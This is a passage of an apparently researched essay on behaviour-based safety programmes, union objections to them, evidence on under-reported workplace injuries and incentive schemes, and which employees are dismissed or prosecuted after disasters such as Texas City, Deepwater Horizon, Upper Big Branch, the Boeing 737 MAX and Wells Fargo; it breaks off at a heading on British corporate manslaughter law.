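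In practice the separation can be stricter. Hopkins quotes a behavioural safety manual that warns observers not to pursue problems with physical conditions, because managers may resent "unwarranted interference". The manual does ask observers to find out why people behaved as they did. But an observer who learns that an operator used a magnet because of the quota, and must leave the quota to someone else, may reasonably doubt that asking served any purpose.

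Hopkins also argues that even a well-run programme would struggle to detect some important risks. Observers can only count acts that are visible and frequent, such as wearing gloves or holding a handrail. The risks people take to restart a stalled process are rarer, but he considers them a common cause of accidents. At the packaging plant, where cartons jam about once an hour, a 15-minute observation would coincide with a jam roughly one time in four. Even then, an operator watched by a colleague would probably leave the magnet alone and take the full six minutes, so she could score 100% every month and still be hurt using the magnet when nobody was observing her.

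Some dangerous acts don't look dangerous to anyone. Workers at the Longford gas plant near Melbourne triggered an explosion in 1998 while trying to restart a pump. Hopkins writes that neither they, their supervisors nor the plant manager had realized the restart was unsafe, so no observer would have caught it. A checklist also doesn't cover the decisions of senior managers, such as NASA's decision to launch the Challenger space shuttle against engineers' advice.

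He thinks the tendency to blame is also built in. He argues that people usually assign blame where their explanation stops, and that a programme that explains accidents by unsafe acts stops at the worker. Managers can resist this if they make a deliberate effort to keep asking why.

The charge that programmes divide workers applies to every programme in which colleagues watch each other, but how much harm this does depends on whether people trust the company. Hopkins reports that trust between workers and managers separates programmes that work from those that don't. This gives an employer a practical reason to take union opposition seriously even if it thinks the union is wrong. Hopkins suggests starting with the managers, as Shell did in Britain when it had staff appraise every manager's commitment to safety and gave each senior manager a personal report.

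### Unions that took part

Not all unions refused behaviour-based safety. Around 2009, Railroad Workers United accused the two largest American rail unions, the United Transportation Union (UTU) and the Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers and Trainmen (BLET), of leaving the decision to their local branches. The UTU was promoting guidelines for the Union Pacific programme, and some BLET bodies had agreed to introduce "Work Practices Observations" at another railroad, BNSF.

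By the group's account, branches responded inconsistently. Some opposed the programmes outright, and others put the question to a vote. In some places members carried on as observers after their own branch had come out against it. The group thought some had joined to get paid to stay at home, keep out of the weather, or avoid nights and weekends. Railroad Workers United's *RWU Resolution on Building Real Rail Safety* (2008) says numerous branches had left joint safety committees "in disgust and protest" because managers went on disciplining and firing people while the programmes ran.

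This account comes from a group campaigning against the union leaders it describes. A UTU leader might have answered that a railroad was going to run the programme anyway, and that it was better to have some say in the rules. Railroad Workers United still says in its current statement, *Oppose “Behavior-Based Safety”*, that using union members as observers causes conflict and weakens the union's own safety work.

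### What unions want instead

At its 27th Congress, the IUF resolved to educate workers about the dangers of behavioural programmes. It wants employers instead to find and correct hazards using the hierarchy of controls, investigate accidents and near misses jointly with unions, and protect anyone who reports an injury. Workers Uniting asks for much the same measures.

American unions have some leverage, because the law requires employers to bargain with them over health and safety. Lessin says that when employers proposed behavioural programmes, unions have demanded bargaining and countered with a plan for finding and removing hazards. They have backed this up by putting fluorescent stickers on hazards, or by posting a sign on the union noticeboard that counts the days since they asked managers to fix something. Railroad Workers United recommends the Triangle of Prevention, a programme that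 an American oil and chemical workers' union developed to correct workplace conditions rather than workers' behaviour.

The newest statement of this kind, UE's *A Safe and Healthy Workplace for All*, is a convention resolution that refers to events in 2025. It calls on local branches to set up "strong independent health and safety committees" and train their members, but it doesn't mention behaviour-based safety by name.

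Few of these proposals exclude behaviour entirely. The 2008 rail resolution calls for a union-based programme that considers "both worker behavior AND hazard elimination". The VTHC kit lists questions for judging a programme. Some are too blunt to be much use, because any programme that involves observing people at work automatically fails. Others are more discriminating and are about whether the programme also counts what managers do, such as how many safety concerns they resolve each week and how many hazards they eliminate or engineer out every three months.

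## Do behaviour-based programmes reduce injuries, or only reported injuries?

Companies often record fewer injuries after they adopt behaviour-based safety. Sellers of the programmes conclude that workers are safer, while unions suspect that workers have learned not to report injuries. Both can be partly right about the same plant. A company usually records only the injuries that someone reports, so its count can fall because fewer workers get hurt, because fewer injuries are reported, or both.

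### The results from 73 sites

Thomas Krause, the consultant who later withdrew his claim that behaviour causes 80% to 90% of incidents, reported some of the most impressive results. In 1999 he, Seymour and Sloat published injury data from 73 sites that had introduced behavioural programmes, comparing up to five years of each site's injuries with its own record from before the programme. According to Krause (2001), in *Moving to the 2nd Generation in Behavior-Based Safety*, injuries fell from their pre-programme level by an average of 26% in the first year and 69% by the fifth.

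Krause was not a neutral judge, since he had been advising companies on such programmes since 1979 and the sites used the kind he sold. The study also had no separate control group of similar sites without a programme. Krause addresses this with a "multiple baseline" design, which compares sites that started at different times. If injuries at each site fall only after its own start date, something that affects every site at once, such as a recession, is an unlikely cause. But the design can't rule out changes that arrive together with the programme. A company that hires a safety consultant may repair its machine guards in the same year, and its workers may start to fear the consequences of reporting a cut hand.

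Luck is also less of a concern here than one might expect. Companies might buy a programme after an unusually bad year and then improve by chance, but Krause says sites with low injury rates did as well as sites with high ones, and this kind of luck would produce most of its improvement in the first year.

Dropout is harder to dismiss, because "up to five years" means that some sites supplied less data than others. Suppose ten sites start a programme. Four cut their injuries by 65% immediately and the other six never improve, so the average reduction in the first year is 26%. If those six then drop out, the average in the fifth year is 65%, although no site has improved since the first year. This may not be what happened at Krause's sites, but the two published averages would look much the same either way.

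Jaime Hermann and colleagues compared a Mexican car plant that had a behaviour-based programme with sister plants that didn't. Florida Tech's *Safety Saves Billions*, an enthusiastic university article, reports that they found 92% fewer first-time medical visits at the plant with the programme. The rate of severe injuries, such as broken bones and amputations, fell by 96%. Underreporting could explain some of the difference in medical visits, since workers can hide a bruise from the company clinic, but it probably doesn't explain the fall in severe injuries, which are much harder to hide. The programme was studied at only one plant, which may have differed from its sister plants in other ways.

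### An improvement on paper

The number of injuries in a company's log is roughly the number of real injuries multiplied by the share that workers report. Suppose the packaging plant has ten real injuries every year. Before the programme, workers report 80% of them, so the log shows eight. Afterwards they report 50%, so the log shows five. The company can announce a 37.5% improvement even though the number of real injuries hasn't changed.

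Reported injuries can also rise when real injuries fall. If a better programme cut real injuries from ten to seven and raised the reporting rate from 50% to 80%, the number reported would rise from 5 to 5.6. The company would appear slightly less safe, although injuries had fallen by 30%.

The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much of Krause's result under-reporting could explain. If workers had reported 80% of injuries at the start, a fall to about 59% would account for the whole first-year improvement. To produce the fifth-year drop of 69%, reporting would have to fall to about 25%. If reporting fell from 80% to 50%, the recorded drop of 69% would still mean a real drop of about half, so under-reporting could greatly exaggerate the improvement without accounting for all of it.

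### How many injuries go missing

Kyung, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors*, reviewed 20 American studies and found that between 20% and 91% of workers had not reported their injuries or illnesses. The range is wide partly because the studies measured different things. The highest figure is the share of nursing-home workers with recent back pain who had not filed for workers' compensation, while the lowest is the share of apprentice carpenters who had ever failed to tell their managers about an injury.

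Under-reporting also depends on how severe the injury is. In one Michigan study, 74% of workers with a diagnosed repetitive-strain condition had not filed a compensation claim, compared with 25% of those who missed more than seven days of work. Counting only serious injuries therefore gives a better picture than counting all injuries, though it would still miss a quarter of these more serious cases.

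Workers seem to report a smaller share of their injuries where the safety climate is poor. *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms*, a study of a Korean semiconductor company, cites research by Probst and colleagues in which workers left 47% of eligible injuries unreported in organizations with a good safety climate and 81% in those with a poor one. At those rates, a company with a good climate and 100 injuries would record 53, while one with a poor climate and 200 injuries would record 38 and look safer to anyone comparing their logs.

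Under-reporting can occur without a behavioural programme. *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* estimates that the official register missed 27% of injuries in 2013, and that estimate excludes smaller private firms, which report less. Under-reporting therefore counts against a programme only if the gap between real and recorded injuries widens when the programme starts.

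### Do prizes and punishments keep people quiet?

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked for evidence on this in GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012). It distinguished "rate-based" schemes, which reward low injury numbers, from "behavior-based" ones, which reward acts such as suggesting a safety improvement. (The second term is confusing, because GAO was describing a type of prize and not behaviour-based safety as a whole.)

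GAO found six studies from the previous decade on incentive schemes. Only two had tested whether the schemes affected reporting, and neither found an effect. But both measured what workers believed about reporting, which may differ from what they did, and one surveyed nurses in just two states. Several of the more than 50 experts and officials GAO interviewed thought that rate-based schemes could discourage reports, especially when a whole team loses its reward because of one person's injury. They also explained that the question is hard to study because researchers usually can't see workers' medical records, so they can't identify people who didn't report their injuries.

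*Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-Related Injuries Among Union Carpenters* (Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues, 2013) reports an anonymous survey of 1,020 apprentices in three union training programmes. According to Safety+Health's *Fear of discipline may discourage injury reporting*, 58% had worked on jobs that rewarded people for avoiding injury or penalized them for being hurt. Rewards were not related to reporting, but reporting was 50% less common where employers disciplined injured workers. Nearly one in six carpenters knew of a colleague who had used private insurance to hide a work injury, according to ISHN's *If you get hurt and report it, you will be replaced*.

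Kyung and colleagues read the carpenters' results even more favourably to employers. They list both incentives and coaching for unsafe behaviour as associated with more reporting. Of the practices in the survey, coaching is the most similar to what an observer does in a behavioural programme, so this is some evidence against the view that such programmes inherently discourage reporting. But the survey covers only one point in time, and employers who coach may simply treat workers better in general.

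Punishment has a worse record than prizes. GAO describes a study of a large retail chain in which drug tests after accidents seemed to discourage workers from reporting minor injuries that were easy to hide. Such policies are also more common. GAO estimated that in 2010 about 22% of American manufacturers rewarded workers for low injury rates, while 56% tested for drugs or alcohol after an incident and 69% had a system for disciplining unsafe behaviour. Some of that discipline doesn't depend on an injury, as when a company warns someone for not wearing goggles.

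Some companies ask a manufacturer for its injury rate before signing a contract, which gives employers another reason to want a low rate. Among contractors whose customers had asked, 38% had a rate-based scheme, compared with 13% of the others.

### What American employers may do

A 2016 OSHA rule forbids employers to retaliate against employees for reporting injuries. OSHA's guidance that year on how the rule applied to prizes and drug tests worried many employers. *Clarification of OSHA's Position on Workplace Safety Incentive Programs* (Stille, 2018), a later memo, interpreted the rule more permissively and replaced any earlier guidance that conflicted with that interpretation. Under the memo, a company may withhold a bonus because of a reported injury if it has taken "adequate precautions" to ensure that employees feel free to report.

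A written promise not to retaliate may not be enough, particularly if the bonus is large. Stille suggests adding rewards for finding hazards, training on the right to report, or a way to measure whether workers are willing to report. An employer that uses drug tests to investigate an accident should test everyone whose conduct could have contributed, not only the person who got hurt. The Massachusetts plant with the safety bingo, where anyone who reported an injury had to take a drug test, would have trouble meeting that standard.

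OSHA had been stricter with the employers it presents as models. In 2011 it barred prizes tied to injury rates from one of its voluntary programmes, whose members are exempt from routine inspections. GAO reports that OSHA extended the ban to a similar programme for smaller employers in 2013. The agency evidently thought such prizes could distort the numbers it relied on, even though the two studies of reporting had found no effect.

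Compliance advisers were still circulating Stille's memo in 2026. OSHA has also left the injury log much as it was. In July 2025 it withdrew a proposed column for musculoskeletal disorders. The withdrawal did not change employers' recordkeeping duties, according to Mondaq's *OSHA Issues NPRMs Affecting 26 Standards, Proposes Key Changes for Employers*.

### Compared with guards, inspections and laws

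Even if a programme prevents real injuries, the money might have prevented more if spent on other safety measures. Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues (2022), in *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, compared the main options by reviewing 100 studies. Sixteen were randomized trials, 30 compared changes in a treated group with changes in a control group, and the other 54 tracked injuries or a substitute measure over time. The reviewers rated about a third of the studies as high quality. Their search ended in July 2015, so the review leaves out later studies.

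They found strong evidence that changing the organization or the group works better than trying to change individuals. Engineering controls worked best, especially when nobody at the workplace had to decide whether to use them. One example is an interlock that can't be defeated with a magnet, as opposed to a rule against using magnets. Combinations of measures also had moderate to strong effects, particularly if they included engineering controls.

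Laws and enforcement had smaller effects, though enforcement worked more consistently. A measure with a small effect can still prevent many injuries if it covers enough people. For example, a new guard that halves injuries at a plant with 40 a year would prevent 20 a year, while a regulation that prevents 2% of injuries at 10,000 such plants would prevent 8,000.

Dyreborg and colleagues rated coaching, feedback and safety training as less effective, and thought training did not work without other measures. They called the evidence on behaviour-based safety insufficient or limited, which is different from finding that it fails. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* puts group goal-setting and feedback under changes to "climate", a category with modest effects over short periods, although a seller of behavioural programmes would call these core parts of the product.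 One study in that category, at a British cellophane film factory, counted injuries. Another, in hospital operating rooms, measured staff behaviour, so it can't show directly whether fewer staff got hurt.

Wirth and Sigurdsson (2008), who advocate behavioural methods, write that nothing reduces injuries better than eliminating hazards through engineering or administrative controls. They add that behaviour matters at every level of the hierarchy of controls, because people often have to change what they do before a control can work. For example, a ventilation hood protects nobody if staff leave it switched off.

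### Hopkins's middle position

Hopkins thinks behavioural programmes can be "a reasonable component" of safety management but should never be the central one. Like Heinrich's critics, he objects to explaining an accident by a single cause. In his example, a worker falls down a staircase because he isn't holding the handrail. He is carrying tools in both hands because a second trip would take too long and his supervisor is pressing him to finish. The stairs are also much steeper than a building code would allow in a house.

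Hopkins accepts that a campaign to hold the handrail could prevent some of these falls even if the stairs stay the same, but he thinks better stairs or less hurry might prevent more. Krause's view is closer to this than the dispute over these programmes would suggest. He calls an unsafe act "enabled" if the worker could easily have done the safe thing, "difficult" if that would have taken extra effort, and "non-enabled" if it was impossible, as when there is no handrail. In many facilities, he reports, the difficult and non-enabled acts were more frequent than the enabled ones. If that is right, most of what an observer marks as unsafe there needs a change to the workplace, and a programme that only talks to workers leaves most of the problem in place.

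Hopkins concludes that the programmes work only sometimes. His view that trust makes the difference is plausible, but his source is a 1999 trade-magazine article by Dan Petersen, Heinrich's later co-author, which is weak support for such a definite rule.

His case is stronger on rare disasters. In 1994 an explosion at the Moura coal mine in Queensland killed 11 men. Explosive gas had been building up, and the mine was going to explode regardless of who was underground or what they were doing. Checking that every man on the shift wore his helmet correctly would not have prevented the deaths, which depended on the managers' decision to send the men underground.

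Injury statistics can also miss a growing risk of rare disasters. Suppose a chemical plant has 40 minor injuries a year and a one-in-200 annual chance of an explosion. After it starts a programme, injuries fall to 12, but managers put off maintenance and the annual chance of an explosion doubles to one in 100. The plant still has about a 95% chance of going the next five years without an explosion, in which case its record will show only the fall in injuries. Even among 73 such plants, the expected number of explosions over five years would be about four instead of two, a difference that could easily be chance. The Texas City refinery had tied workers' bonuses to low injury rates before its explosion in 2005.

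Hopkins still thinks frontline workers can contribute to safety. He argues that warning signs always precede major accidents, so a company that starts observing behaviour should also start or revive a system for reporting hazards, and act on the reports. He describes a scheme at the mining company Xstrata Coal in which workers stop before a job, look for hazards of any kind and tell their supervisor. The scheme avoids many of the objections to behavioural checklists, though he warns that it can decay into filling out cards that nobody reads.

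### Which union claims hold up

The unions' claim that removing hazards works better than correcting workers is well supported, including by Dyreborg and colleagues and some researchers who work on behavioural methods. The unions also have reasonable evidence that punishing injured people leads to injuries going unreported, although much of it comes from one survey of carpenters describing their own building sites.

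The unions' claim that prizes discourage reporting is weaker. The studies that looked for this effect didn't find it, though they relied on what workers remembered or believed and may have missed it. A team that loses its rice and beans because one member reports a sprain has an obvious reason to pressure that person, and it would be surprising if this never happened. I would still advise a company against such prizes, but a union that presents the effect as proven is claiming more than the research shows.

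The evidence doesn't support a blanket claim that the programmes only hide injuries. Under-reporting doesn't easily explain the fall in severe injuries at the Mexican plant, or all of the 69% reduction at Krause's sites. The AFL-CIO describes these practices as illegal, but that doesn't fit the current American rules very well, since OSHA allows a prize for an injury-free month under some conditions. The description fits much better where an employer punishes someone for reporting an injury.

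Several union objections have barely been tested. Krause says his results were as good at union sites as elsewhere, but injury rates can't show whether the observers had set members against each other or weakened the union's safety committee. The claim that programmes draw money and attention away from fixing hazards should be easier to check, by comparing repairs before and after a programme starts with repairs at similar sites. Hopkins repeats that claim, but he cites Lessin, who was already making it for the unions.

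## Who is prosecuted or dismissed after a corporate disaster?

After a serious enough accident, a company has to explain itself to prosecutors as well as to its own staff. American federal law holds a company guilty of a crime only if someone who worked for it committed one. A company's confession therefore implies at least one guilty person, but in most settled cases prosecutors charge no individuals.

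### How often prosecutors charge individuals

The best figures come from *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (2015), in which the legal scholar Brandon Garrett examined 306 deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements between American companies and federal prosecutors from 2001 to 2014. These agreements let a company avoid a conviction if it pays and promises to reform. Prosecutors also charged officers or employees in 104 of the cases (34%), 414 people in all. They included 26 chief executives, 28 chief financial officers, 13 presidents and 59 vice-presidents, together 30% of the total. Garrett describes most of the defendants as middle managers, so the typical one was neither a chief executive nor a frontline worker.

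Middle managers don't necessarily run the greatest risk of being charged. A company has one chief executive at a time, and prosecutors charged 26 of them across 306 companies, or about one for every twelve companies. They charged 288 people outside the four top ranks, which is less than one per company. In a company with 200 middle managers, prosecutors would have to charge about 17 of them for the average manager to run the same risk as the chief executive.

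Prosecutors won convictions against 308 of the 414 defendants, and 42% of those convicted went to jail, for an average of 40 months. Judges or juries threw out 15% of the cases, including those dismissed before trial, a failure rate Garrett considers far higher than is typical for white-collar crime.

In 2015 the Justice Department tried to hold more individuals accountable. Under the "Yates Memo", written by the deputy attorney general, a company could get credit for cooperating only if it identified everyone involved in the misconduct, whatever their rank. *Declining Corporate Prosecutions* (Garrett 2019) extended an earlier count to 2018 and found no visible effect. Over the whole period, prosecutors charged individuals in 134 of 497 cases, or 27%. A batch of lenient settlements with Swiss banks in 2015 lowered that share. In 2017 and 2018 the share was 32%, about the same as before the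 memo.

Later figures are harder to compare. A Justice Department official said the department's criminal division had charged more than 290 people in 2023, 30 of them executives, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Corporate Guilty Pleas Coming Soon, Says US Criminal Chief*. The division's Fraud Section charged 265 people in 2025, according to JD Supra's *Takeaways From DOJ Fraud Section's 2025 Year in Review*. Both totals presumably include many people who never worked for a large company. The rank of those charged also depends a good deal on the crime. *What the C-Suite Needs to Know About FCPA Prosecutions* (Barber, 2018) reported that 53% of the individuals charged in foreign bribery cases held top executive posts.

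Prosecutions of companies have become rarer. Public Citizen's *During Biden’s Final Year, Prosecutions of Corporate Criminals Fell* counted 80 in the 2024 fiscal year, the fewest in three decades. In a 2025 memo quoted by the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026), Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche told prosecutors in foreign bribery cases to focus on individuals and not to "attribute nonspecific malfeasance to corporate structures". Prosecutors may see a latent condition, such as years of deferred maintenance, as nonspecific malfeasance.

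### Five cases side by side

Most of Garrett's settlements concern offences such as fraud and bribery, and few followed a disaster. The table therefore compares four fatal disasters and one banking scandal.

| Case | What failed | Who made the earlier decisions | Whom the company dismissed or prosecutors charged | Result for those charged | What the company paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas City, 2005 (15 dead) | An overfilled tower with an unsafe vent | Executives who cut budgets, managers who kept the vent | Six refinery workers dismissed | Nobody charged | $50 million criminal fine, over $2 billion in civil settlements |
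| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 (11 dead) | A well seal, and the test of it | Engineers and managers at three companies | Two rig supervisors and a few others charged | Acquittals and misdemeanours, no prison | $4 billion in criminal penalties, far more in civil ones |
| Upper Big Branch, 2010 (29 dead) | Control of methane and coal dust | Managers up to the chief executive | Staff from a security chief to the chief executive charged | Convictions and prison | $209 million, paid by the firm that bought the mine |
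| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 (346 dead) | Software that trusted one sensor | Engineers and programme managers | Chief technical pilot charged, chief executive dismissed | Acquittal | $2.5 billion in 2021, more in 2025 |
| Wells Fargo, to 2016 | Sales goals that staff met with fake accounts | Heads of the retail bank | About 5,300 staff dismissed, head of the retail bank charged | Guilty plea, probation | $185 million in 2016, $3 billion in 2020 |

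### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery were restarting a distillation tower. Contrary to the written procedure, they pumped in flammable liquid for more than three hours with the drain valve shut. The tower overflowed into a vent drum and stack, which sprayed liquid over the site, and the vapour exploded. Everyone who died was a contractor working in or near office trailers, the nearest of which BP had put 121 feet from the drum.

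BP published interim findings eight weeks later. Petroleum News' *BP accepts responsibility for explosion* (2005) reports that BP's investigators concluded the explosion would not have occurred if the unit's managers had supervised the start-up properly or if operators had followed procedures. The investigators also recommended changes to the vents and trailers. The company announced discipline, up to dismissal, for the supervisors and hourly workers who had been running the unit. The United Steelworkers said BP had ignored the union's advice to connect the vent to a flare, which would have burned off the vapour. EHS Today's *United Steelworkers to BP* quotes a union director as saying, "Blaming workers doesn't solve the problem of unsafe conditions."

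The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007), the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, found that the level gauge showed the operators less than nine feet of liquid and falling when the level was 158 feet. The gauge's calibration relied on data sheets that had probably not changed since 1975, and a separate high-level alarm failed. The operators had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. One operator staffed a control board that used to have two, while also running two other units. BP's own hazard review had recommended a second operator during start-ups, but the refinery never provided one. Leaving the valve shut was also less unusual than it sounds, since crews had departed from the procedure in almost every start-up since 2000 and BP had not investigated any of them.

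The U.S. Chemical Safety Board traced many of these conditions to decisions by executives and managers. After BP merged with Amoco, which had owned the refinery, the group's chief executive ordered a 25% cut in fixed spending at its refineries. In 2004 executives asked for another 25%. Engineers had proposed connecting the vent to a flare in 2002, but managers chose a cheaper option. The refinery's 2005 safety plan listed as a key risk that "Texas City kills someone in the next 12-18 months". In its full report, the Board warned that targeting operators' and supervisors' mistakes would miss the causes whose removal could prevent most accidents.

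A team of BP executives and lawyers also examined managers' responsibility in a confidential review, which it finished in February 2007 and a court later released over the company's objections. According to EHS Today's *BP Report* (2007), the team fully supported the dismissal of six refinery workers, but it also found that four managers, including two vice-presidents, had failed in their duties. It advised BP to end their employment "on fair and just terms". It placed John Manzoni, who ran refining worldwide, in a lower tier of accountability. It concluded that he should have done more about the risks but had not contributed to the root causes. Manzoni left that year to run another oil company. The chief executive, John Browne, had resigned two days before the report came out, but he did so because a newspaper planned to publish details of his private life, according to The Washington Times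 (2007).

BP pleaded guilty to a felony under the Clean Air Act over the Texas City refinery explosion, which killed 15 people. Victims argued that the $50 million fine should be as much as $3.2 billion, according to ABA Journal's *BP Pleads Guilty in Texas Refinery Explosion That Killed 15*, but the judge accepted the deal. The Clean Air Act allowed a felony charge, whereas the federal offence of killing a worker through a wilful safety violation is a misdemeanour with a maximum of six months in prison. TapRooT's *BP Agrees to Plead Guilty to Felony for Texas City Refinery Explosion* quotes the local US attorney as saying that "supervisors, management people, operators" had known of defects, but prosecutors charged none of them.

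BP dismissed six workers after the explosion, but hazards remained at the refinery. The company paid a $21 million OSHA penalty soon after the explosion and another $50.6 million because inspectors found in 2009 that it had failed to fix hazards, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *BP to pay $50.6 million to resolve US Labor Department litigation* (2010).

### Two rig supervisors and a pilot

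One evening in April 2010, oil and gas escaped from a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. Earlier that evening, the crew had tested whether the well was sealed. Pressure in the drill pipe kept building when it should have stayed at zero, a sign of a leak, but the crew settled on a harmless explanation. BP's two supervisors on the rig, Robert Kaluza and Donald Vidrine, accepted the result.

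The presidential commission that investigated the spill reported in 2011 that BP had no standard procedure for running or interpreting this test. It identified the root cause as a failure of management at BP and its contractors, Halliburton and Transocean, and noted that many of the decisions that added risk had also saved time and money. Prosecutors nevertheless charged no one but Kaluza and Vidrine over the deaths. They also charged a former vice-president, but for allegedly misleading Congress after the explosion about how much oil was leaking.

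BP pleaded guilty to 11 counts of felony manslaughter, according to the Department of Justice. It admitted that its two supervisors, Vidrine and Kaluza, had negligently caused the deaths. The courts dismissed the matching counts against the supervisors, ruling that the law covered people who run a ship, not people who drill a well from one. Prosecutors dropped the remaining manslaughter charges in 2015, so neither man was convicted of manslaughter. Vidrine pleaded guilty to a pollution misdemeanour and got ten months' probation. A jury acquitted Kaluza of the same charge. Another jury had already acquitted the vice-president.

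The Boeing prosecution followed a similar course. The company had added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. False readings triggered MCAS repeatedly on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both airliners crashed.

Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot, dealt with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) officials who decided how much training pilots would need. He did not design MCAS, but he had persuaded the officials to leave it out of the pilots' manuals. In late 2016 he discovered in a simulator that the software also worked at low speeds, and told a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Prosecutors alleged that he then hid the change. His lawyers replied that Boeing's engineers had never properly told him about it and that he was a scapegoat.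 In March 2022 a jury acquitted him after deliberating for less than two hours.

In 2020, investigators for the transport committee of the US House of Representatives blamed the 737 MAX crashes on engineers' faulty assumptions, a lack of openness among Boeing's managers, and weak oversight by the FAA. Avoiding simulator training for pilots was a commercial goal of the whole programme, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the training turned out to be necessary. Yet in the settlement of January 2021, prosecutors and Boeing attributed the deception to two technical pilots and agreed that senior management had not facilitated it. Less than a tenth of the $2.5 billion settlement was a criminal penalty, and most of the rest was compensation to airlines.

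Boeing's board dismissed the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in December 2019. He left with stock and pension benefits worth about $62 million. In 2022 he paid $1 million to settle a regulator's claim that he had misled investors about the aircraft's safety, without admitting or denying it.

### The branch staff at Wells Fargo, and their superiors

Wells Fargo dismissed about 5,300 employees between 2011 and 2016 for sales misconduct, such as opening accounts and ordering cards that customers had not asked for. Most were branch staff, though roughly a tenth were managers. Many had sales goals they couldn't meet honestly. The bank's independent directors investigated and reported in 2017 that senior managers in the retail division had called the sales targets "50/50" plans because they expected only half of the regions to reach them.

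The dismissals also helped to hide the problem. According to the directors, the division's leaders treated each case as one employee's wrongdoing, and the chief executive, John Stumpf, found it reassuring that only about 1% of staff lost their jobs over it each year. But that figure included only the employees Wells Fargo caught, and the bank kept dismissing people for years without changing its sales goals enough to stop the misconduct.

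Senior executives eventually faced consequences too. The board took back or cancelled about $69 million in pay awarded to Stumpf and $67 million awarded to Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the retail division. In 2020 a federal banking regulator banned Stumpf from the industry for life, and he paid a $17.5 million penalty. Tolstedt accepted a similar ban and a $17 million penalty in 2023. She also pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination, and a judge sentenced her to three years' probation, including six months of home confinement.

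Both executives and branch staff were therefore punished, but the branch staff lost their jobs years earlier, often with little in savings, and sometimes with a mark on their record that made it hard to work in banking again. The executives kept large fortunes and had lawyers to negotiate for them. The bank should also have listened to some of the branch staff. In 2017 OSHA, which handles some whistleblower complaints, ordered the bank to rehire a manager it had dismissed after he reported suspected fraud, and to pay him about $5.4 million.

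### How prosecutors reached a chief executive

The conviction of Don Blankenship is the clearest exception to the pattern of prosecutions stopping at lower-ranking staff. He ran Massey Energy, which owned the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia. In April 2010 a methane ignition there set off a huge explosion of coal dust. Federal mine inspectors concluded that Massey had let the dust build up, neglected the water sprays that suppress sparks, and recorded hazards in its internal books that it left out of the official log. Guards at the gate also warned people underground when inspectors arrived.

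Prosecutors worked up the company hierarchy, convicting the mine's security chief of lying to investigators and trying to destroy documents. The mine superintendent pleaded guilty to conspiracy. The head of another Massey subsidiary then admitted to a similar conspiracy and implicated Blankenship in court. All three went to prison.

The case against Blankenship was unusually strong because he had managed the mine so closely. He received production figures every half hour and regular reports of safety violations, and he had turned down requests for more staff. He had also recorded his own phone calls, and in one he wondered whether, without the federal inspectors, "we'd blow ourselves up". In December 2015 a jury convicted him of conspiring to wilfully violate mine safety standards. An appeal court upheld the conviction in 2017, accepting that reckless disregard for the standards could count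 as wilful.

Blankenship's offence was only a misdemeanour, and the judge gave him the maximum sentence, one year in prison and a $250,000 fine. The superintendent had received 21 months, and the security chief three years. The jury acquitted Blankenship of the more serious charges, which concerned what he had told investors, and did not have to decide whether he caused the deaths of the 29 miners. He still blames the explosion on natural gas and on ventilation changes that regulators required.

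### Why the law tends to reach downward

Top executives at most large companies don't leave evidence like Blankenship's. At Texas City, a prosecutor could have shown which valve stayed shut, when, and which line of the procedure this violated. A case against the executive who cut the budget would have been much harder to make, because the cut came six years before the explosion and applied to many refineries, and dozens of other people decided how to carry it out. The executive could truthfully say that he had never heard of the level gauge. For this reason, Garrett considers intent especially difficult to prove in complex organizations.

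Some laws also make executives harder to convict than crew members. Under the steamboat-era statute that prosecutors tried to use against the Deepwater Horizon supervisors, a court can convict a crew member for negligence, but an executive of the company that owns the ship is guilty only if he "knowingly and willfully" caused or allowed the fault. There is a reason for the difference, since a crew member is there to see the danger and an executive usually isn't, but it also rewards executives for not finding out about the danger.

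British prosecutors have struggled to prove what managers knew, even when the company has already conceded the case. In 2017 the supermarket chain Tesco agreed to pay a £129 million fine over false accounts. The Serious Fraud Office reports that it charged three former senior managers and convicted none of them. According to the law firm TLT (2022), the trial judge said the "real weakness" was in proving what two of the men knew. Ashurst, another law firm, describes a later case in which the only person convicted was a project manager who pleaded guilty to taking bribes.

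According to DLA Piper (2021), Tesco was one of four British companies that accepted criminal liability on the basis that senior employees were guilty, but the prosecutions of those employees then failed. A company may have good reasons to settle even if it could win at trial, because a settlement ends the uncertainty, reassures investors and mostly costs shareholders rather than the people negotiating it. Employees implicated by the agreement haven't agreed to it and may spend years clearing their names. Most of the American agreements also required ethics training for employees, the same remedy the packaging company chose, according to a review of one of Garrett's books in The New York Review of Books.

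Garrett (2016) explains in *The Metamorphosis of Corporate Criminal Prosecutions* that prosecutors also depend on companies to tell them who did what. A large company runs its own investigation, chooses which emails to search and hands over the results in return for leniency. Senior managers may control the investigation. Sally Yates, whose memo was meant to hold higher-ranking people accountable, warned companies against offering "the vice president in charge of going to jail". But Garrett asks how prosecutors would know whether a company had identified everyone.

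Prosecutors can also give companies credit for dismissing employees. In 2016 the Justice Department declined to prosecute Johnson Controls, an American manufacturer, over bribery in China. It noted that the company had parted with all 16 employees the company found to be involved, according to Garrett's 2020 article on declining prosecutions. The 16 included senior executives of the Chinese subsidiary, so the company did not simply sacrifice junior staff. Still, a company that knows prosecutors will count dismissals in its favor has a motive to dismiss people.

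Cases need not stop with subordinates. At Upper Big Branch, prosecutors worked their way up using the cooperation of individuals, not the company. The chief executive had left by then, and the company's new owner had no reason to protect him. Prosecutors are likely to have less evidence when the people under suspicion still run the company.

### What corporate manslaughter law changed in Britain

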